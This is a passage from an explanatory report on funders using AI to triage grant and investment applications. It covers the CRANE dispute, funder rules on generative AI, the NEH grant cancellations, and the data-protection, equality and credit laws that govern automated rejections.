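The second review could also serve as an audit of the AI's rejections if the reviewers did not know which proposals it had rejected. CRANE would help other funders by publishing the result.

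It is less clear who inside CRANE was answerable for the triage. The call document provided for a panel drawn from the leadership team and the Community Advisory Board. In a June talk, CRANE (2026) listed that board under "Advice and Accountability" and named the network's principal investigator and several co-investigators as members. An applicant who complained to the board might therefore have been complaining to people who helped run the competition.

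### What funders allow

UKRI announced its eight measures for grant assessment in the same month as the CRANE dispute. Only one concerns AI-assisted assessment, and it starts with the trial on past applications. That trial cannot cause anyone to lose a grant, because people have already decided on those applications. UKRI lists "the centrality of human judgment to funding decisions" among its principles.

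UKRI may later go further. RoRI's *AI in Funding* describes a talk by Ben Steyn, co-head of the government unit running the trial, about projects that test whether AI can desk-reject applications, review them, and combine other reviews as a meta-reviewer. UKRI also wants to cut its median processing time for applicant-led funding from 195 days in 2025–26 to 90 by the end of the decade, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*.

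Another of the measures, demand management, moves some rejections from UKRI to universities. It usually limits how many applications each university may submit, so the university has to choose among its own researchers. Salmon reports that an earlier review for UKRI warned of shifting the burden to universities, some of which may be less experienced at selecting projects. If a university used a language model to choose, UKRI's promises about human judgement would not protect the researchers it turned down, because they would never have become UKRI applicants.

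#### The June 2026 joint statement

UKRI, Wellcome, Cancer Research UK and other British funders revised their shared rules on generative AI in June, the month CRANE opened its call. According to Wellcome's *Funders joint statement*, they "do not use generative AI tools to make funding decisions". They may use secure versions of these tools to process applications, but will not put confidential applications into public ones.

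The statement does not make clear whether triage counts as a funding decision. Rejecting a proposal before review is a funding decision in the ordinary sense, because the proposal gets no money. But the statement also refers to "final funding decisions", and a funder could argue that triage comes earlier and counts as processing. CRANE did not sign the statement, although its funder did. UKRI could settle both points by stating that every rejection is a funding decision and requiring networks that distribute its money to follow the same rules.

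Earlier advice to UKRI has the same weakness. The Innovation Research Caucus's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025) supported AI for administrative work such as pre-screening, but not for peer review or final decisions. "Pre-screening" could mean either checking that a budget form is present or judging that the science is poor.

*Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding* (Solaun Boada, 2026) divides evaluation more clearly into three parts. The first is formal eligibility, which covers facts such as deadlines and missing documents, and AI can be very useful there. The second is a grey area where someone has to interpret the rules, and the third is merit. The essay also distinguishes AI that informs a decision from AI that determines it. By that test, CRANE's triage determined the result for half the applicants until CRANE agreed to start again.

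#### Rules for reviewers and applicants

Rules for reviewers came before rules for funders. In June 2023, NIH banned reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, partly in response to a letter from scientists, according to a news item reproduced by UKSG (2023). Australia's main research council followed two weeks later after learning of reviews that ChatGPT appeared to have written. That December, NSF told reviewers not to upload proposals to AI tools it had not approved.

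| Funder | Reviewers | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| UKRI and the other British signatories | May not put confidential applications into generative AI tools | May use AI for ideas, translation and editing, but not to write whole sections without human involvement |
| NIH | May not use generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques | May not submit applications substantially developed by AI, or more than six applications a year per lead researcher |
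| NSF | May not upload proposals to unapproved AI tools | Should say whether and how they used AI |
| European Research Council | May not use AI to assess merit, even on their own computers | Remain fully responsible for what they submit |

Most of the reviewer rules are about confidentiality. Britain's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, for example, forbids putting review documents into any AI model because the documents are confidential. A funder running a model on its own secure computers would avoid that objection, but the model might still judge badly. The European Research Council's rule is unusual in dealing with both concerns.

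The penalties fall mainly on applicants. If UKRI upholds an allegation of misconduct involving generative AI, it can reject the application, end existing funding or indefinitely ban the researcher from applying, according to UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*. The joint statement offers no remedy to an applicant whose proposal a funder wrongly gives to an AI tool.

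### The humanities grants cancelled in 2025

In April 2025, the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US federal agency, cancelled more than 1,400 grants, partly because of answers from ChatGPT. Scholarly associations and the Authors Guild, which represents writers, sued in a federal court in New York.

Evidence filed in the case shows that staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each one related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion. They asked for a yes or no, with an explanation of fewer than 120 characters, or about 20 words.

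This method would have been poor even with a perfect model. A local history can relate to diversity "at all" if one chapter covers immigrants, and a short description leaves out most of what reviewers considered when they recommended the grant. ChatGPT was not judging the projects' quality. People had decided that a "yes" was a reason to cancel a grant, and they used the label only to identify which grants to consider.

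In July 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellation of grants held by a group of writers. She found that the writers were likely to prove that the government had punished them for their viewpoints, which the First Amendment forbids. The same reasoning would apply if a staff member had sorted the grants by hand.

The grant holders were in a stronger position than rejected applicants. They had award letters, had often spent some of the money, and knew what they had lost. Their lawyers could use the court process to obtain the prompt and question the people who wrote it. An applicant rejected at screening has no award to defend and may not know a model was involved.

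### What the law requires

Who answers for a decision depends largely on whether the applicant is a person or a company, and whether the money is a grant, a loan or an investment in shares. Few of the relevant laws were written for research grants or venture capital, so it is uncertain how they apply in several of the cases below.

#### Automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. When the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

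In December 2023, the EU's highest court made it harder for a funder to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a member of staff approve each rejection. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated a score predicting whether a woman would repay her debts. A bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

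By the same reasoning, a company that sells scores to research funders could be making decisions under Article 22 if the funders nearly always follow the scores. The court did not set a threshold. At "la Caixa", the human checkers overrule the model often enough to suggest that the foundation does not simply follow it. A funder whose staff confirmed 399 of 400 rejections would find it harder to show that people made the decisions.

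It is also uncertain whether losing a grant is significant enough. The GDPR's examples are an online credit refusal and automated recruitment. A fellowship that pays someone's salary is close to recruitment, while a £10,000 project grant for a professor with a permanent job is much further from it.

The GDPR protects people, not companies. A venture firm's decision to turn down a startup is mainly about a company, but the firm may have profiled the founders to make it. In DealsFlow, the founders' score makes up two-ninths of the total before any reductions. A founder could argue that an automatic rejection based partly on that score affected them personally, though this would be harder to show than in a credit case.

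Rees and his co-author suggest that grant funders use AI to shortlist candidates whose records match the statements in their applications, according to Times Higher Education. This would give polished proposals less of an advantage, but the system would judge the scientist's career as well as the project.

#### The UK's revised rules

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. They allow more automated decisions, with tighter limits on the use of sensitive information such as health or ethnicity. An organisation that makes a significant decision about someone without "meaningful human involvement" must tell them about it and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it.

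CRANE carried out its triage after these rules took effect. The proposals contained personal data, including the researchers' track records, and no person had read the rejected half. If the rejections were significant enough, the applicants had a right to contest them, but the call document described no way to do so. In practice, the promise to look again gave every applicant the human intervention that the law would have allowed them to request.

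#### The equality duty

British public bodies, including UKRI and universities, must consider how their work affects people who differ in characteristics such as sex, race and disability. UKRI has said it will monitor how its new measures affect equality.

In 2020, the Court of Appeal applied the public sector equality duty to facial recognition software used by South Wales Police. The police had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, partly because its manufacturer kept the details secret. The court held that commercial secrecy did not excuse them, because a public body cannot pass this duty on to its supplier. A public funder using a commercial model should therefore run its own tests, such as counting how many applicants in each group fall below the cut-off. A private venture firm does not have this duty.

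#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its strictest rules on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. These include selecting job applicants, deciding who gets into a university, assessing whether a person can repay a loan, and helping public authorities decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services. The list of high-risk uses does not include awarding research grants or investing in companies.

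Some competitions could still fall within the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act. A fellowship that comes with a job may involve recruitment, and a doctoral scholarship may decide who gets a university place. An organisation using a high-risk system must assign trained people with the authority to act to oversee it, and people affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation. However, the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

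#### Credit and contracts in the United States

American law gives a startup more rights when it asks for a loan than when it sells shares. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex or several other characteristics. A lender that turns down a small business must normally notify it within 30 days and, at least if the business asks, give specific reasons.

Suppose a startup asks a bank for a $200,000 loan and a venture fund for a $200,000 investment, and both use the same model to reject it. The bank must be able to explain its decision. The fund does not have to reply, because buying shares is not lending. Convertible notes, which are loans that can later turn into shares, may be a grey area.

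Another federal law, Section 1981, guarantees people of every race the same right to make contracts. It applies to private investors and can also cover grants. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked the Fearless Fund, a venture firm in Atlanta, from running a contest that gave $20,000 grants only to businesses owned by Black women. The court found that the contest probably broke this law, and the firm later ended the contest.

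That case was unusually simple because the contest's rules stated who could enter. A founder rejected by a model would have to prove intentional discrimination and show that the result would have been different but for race. A name-swap test might help show that race changed the result. If a fund's cut-off was 75 and the same pitch consistently scored 74 under one name and 76 under another, the name made the difference. But the founder would need access to the fund's model and prompt to run the test, and the test alone would not prove intent. Section 1981 also does not cover sex discrimination.

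Founders face a further obstacle because the investor's contract may be with the company. In *Domino's Pizza v. McDonald* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the sole owner of a company could not sue under Section 1981 over contracts that belonged to the company. A founder who would not have been a party to the deal might therefore have no personal claim, though the company might have one.

#### California's reporting law

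California requires many venture firms with ties to the state to report each year on the gender, race and other characteristics of the founders they back. The first reports were due in 2026. Founders can decline to answer the survey, and the firms report only totals.

These reports cannot show whether a firm's screening was biased, because they leave out the applicants it rejected. Suppose 20% of a firm's investments went to companies founded by women. The report would look the same whether women had founded 10% of the companies that applied, and so were funded at a higher rate than men, or 40%, and so were funded at a much lower rate.

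| Rule | Grant applicants | Startups seeking equity |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and the UK's new rules | Covers people, if the effect is significant | May cover founders, but not the company |
| UK equality duty | Covers public funders | Does not cover private investors |
| EU AI Act's high-risk list | Does not name research grants | Does not name equity investment |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Does not cover grants | Covers loans, but not sales of shares |
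| Section 1981 | Can cover race discrimination in grants | Covers race discrimination in contracts |
| California's reporting law | Does not apply | Counts only the founders who got money |

### Reasons, records and appeals

Public funders usually give applicants some explanation of a decision and some way to complain about it. NIH sends applicants the reviewers' written criticisms. Applicants can appeal on grounds such as bias or factual error in the review, but not because they disagree with the reviewers' scientific opinions. The EU's main research programme allows complaints about procedure but not about merit.

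These limits make sense for human review, since otherwise almost every unsuccessful applicant could demand another opinion. They are harder to apply to a model. Suppose a proposal describes its control group only in a diagram, but the funder's software extracts only the text, so the model marks the proposal down for having no control group. The applicant has good grounds to complain about a factual error but can do so only if the funder reveals the criticism.

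Applicants who aren't told why they were rejected have to guess. When NSF returned some students' fellowship applications without review, the students speculated online that software had rejected them for using banned words, according to Eos' *Graduate Students’ NSF Fellowship Applications Are Being Returned Without Review*. One worried about the word "black" in a project about bears. There is no evidence that software rejected these students, but they couldn't rule it out. Applicants to a funder that did reject by keyword, without saying so, would be in the same position.

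A funder could send each applicant an explanation written by the model at almost no cost, but a model can produce a plausible reason that had little to do with the score. In a 2025 case about another credit agency, the EU's highest court held that people are entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually used on their data, in a form they can understand. For a system like DealsFlow, that could include the six category scores, the weights and any reductions. The "la Caixa" models would be harder to explain because they learned from past scores and have no written criteria.

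CRANE promised to keep a record of its decision-making until March 2030 but didn't specify what the record would contain. A list of scores would be of little use to someone investigating a complaint, who would need the text the model received, the prompt, the cut-off and the exact version of the model. The provider of a commercial model may also withdraw it before someone complains, so the funder should save the model's full answers when it makes the decision.

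Venture firms generally don't have to explain a rejection, have no appeals process and usually refuse to sign confidentiality agreements before reading a pitch. However, founders in the EU or the UK have the right to ask for a copy of the personal data a firm holds about them, which could include a score for the founding team. Founders whom a firm finds by searching the web, as Freigeist does, are less likely to use this right because they may not know the firm has assessed them.

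There are fair reasons for the difference. A public funder spends taxpayers' money and may be the only realistic source of support for a project. A venture firm has duties to the people whose money it invests, and a startup it rejects can approach dozens of other firms. Those alternatives matter less if many of the firms use the same model.

Public funders could give applicants more protection with modest extra work. They could state in the call for proposals that AI may reject proposals, and let any rejected applicant ask for a person to read theirs. If a model rejected 400 proposals and a fifth of the applicants asked, staff would have 80 extra proposals to read. Confident or well-advised researchers would probably ask more often than others, so the funder would still need to audit a random sample of the rejections.

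### Whether a human signature is enough

Funders often respond to worries about AI by promising that a person will make the final decision. Ian Chapman, UKRI's chief executive, has promised to keep "expert human judgement at the heart of every decision". Naming a responsible person has some value, because applicants know whom to complain to and that person has a reason to be careful.

But a signature does not show that the signer made the decision. CRANE's panel could have ranked the proposals as promised without ever considering the half that AI had removed. In the humanities case, the cancellation letters carried the name of the agency's acting chairman, although DOGE staff had used ChatGPT to label the grants. In the SCHUFA case, the bank made the formal decision, but the court still looked at what the score had contributed.

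An organisation is usually answerable for its decisions whether or not anyone signs them. Public bodies cannot hand their equality duty to a supplier, and a funder that uses a model to process personal data remains responsible for following data protection law. Suppliers may sometimes share the liability. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which makes hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers using its product.

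A person's signature on a model's decision could leave applicants worse off. Article 22 and the UK's new rules apply only when people are not meaningfully involved, so a funder has an incentive to add a reviewer and claim to be exempt. To prevent this, European regulators' guidance requires that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the result. The reviewer also needs time to read the application, and a record of how often they disagree with the model would help show that their involvement is real.

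A practical test is to ask the person who signed a rejection to explain it without referring to the model's score. Someone who has read the proposal should be able to do so in a few sentences. If the signer cannot, responsibility lies mostly with the people who chose the model, wrote its instructions and set the cut-off. In the CRANE case, people had allowed AI to choose which proposals to reject without anyone reading them.
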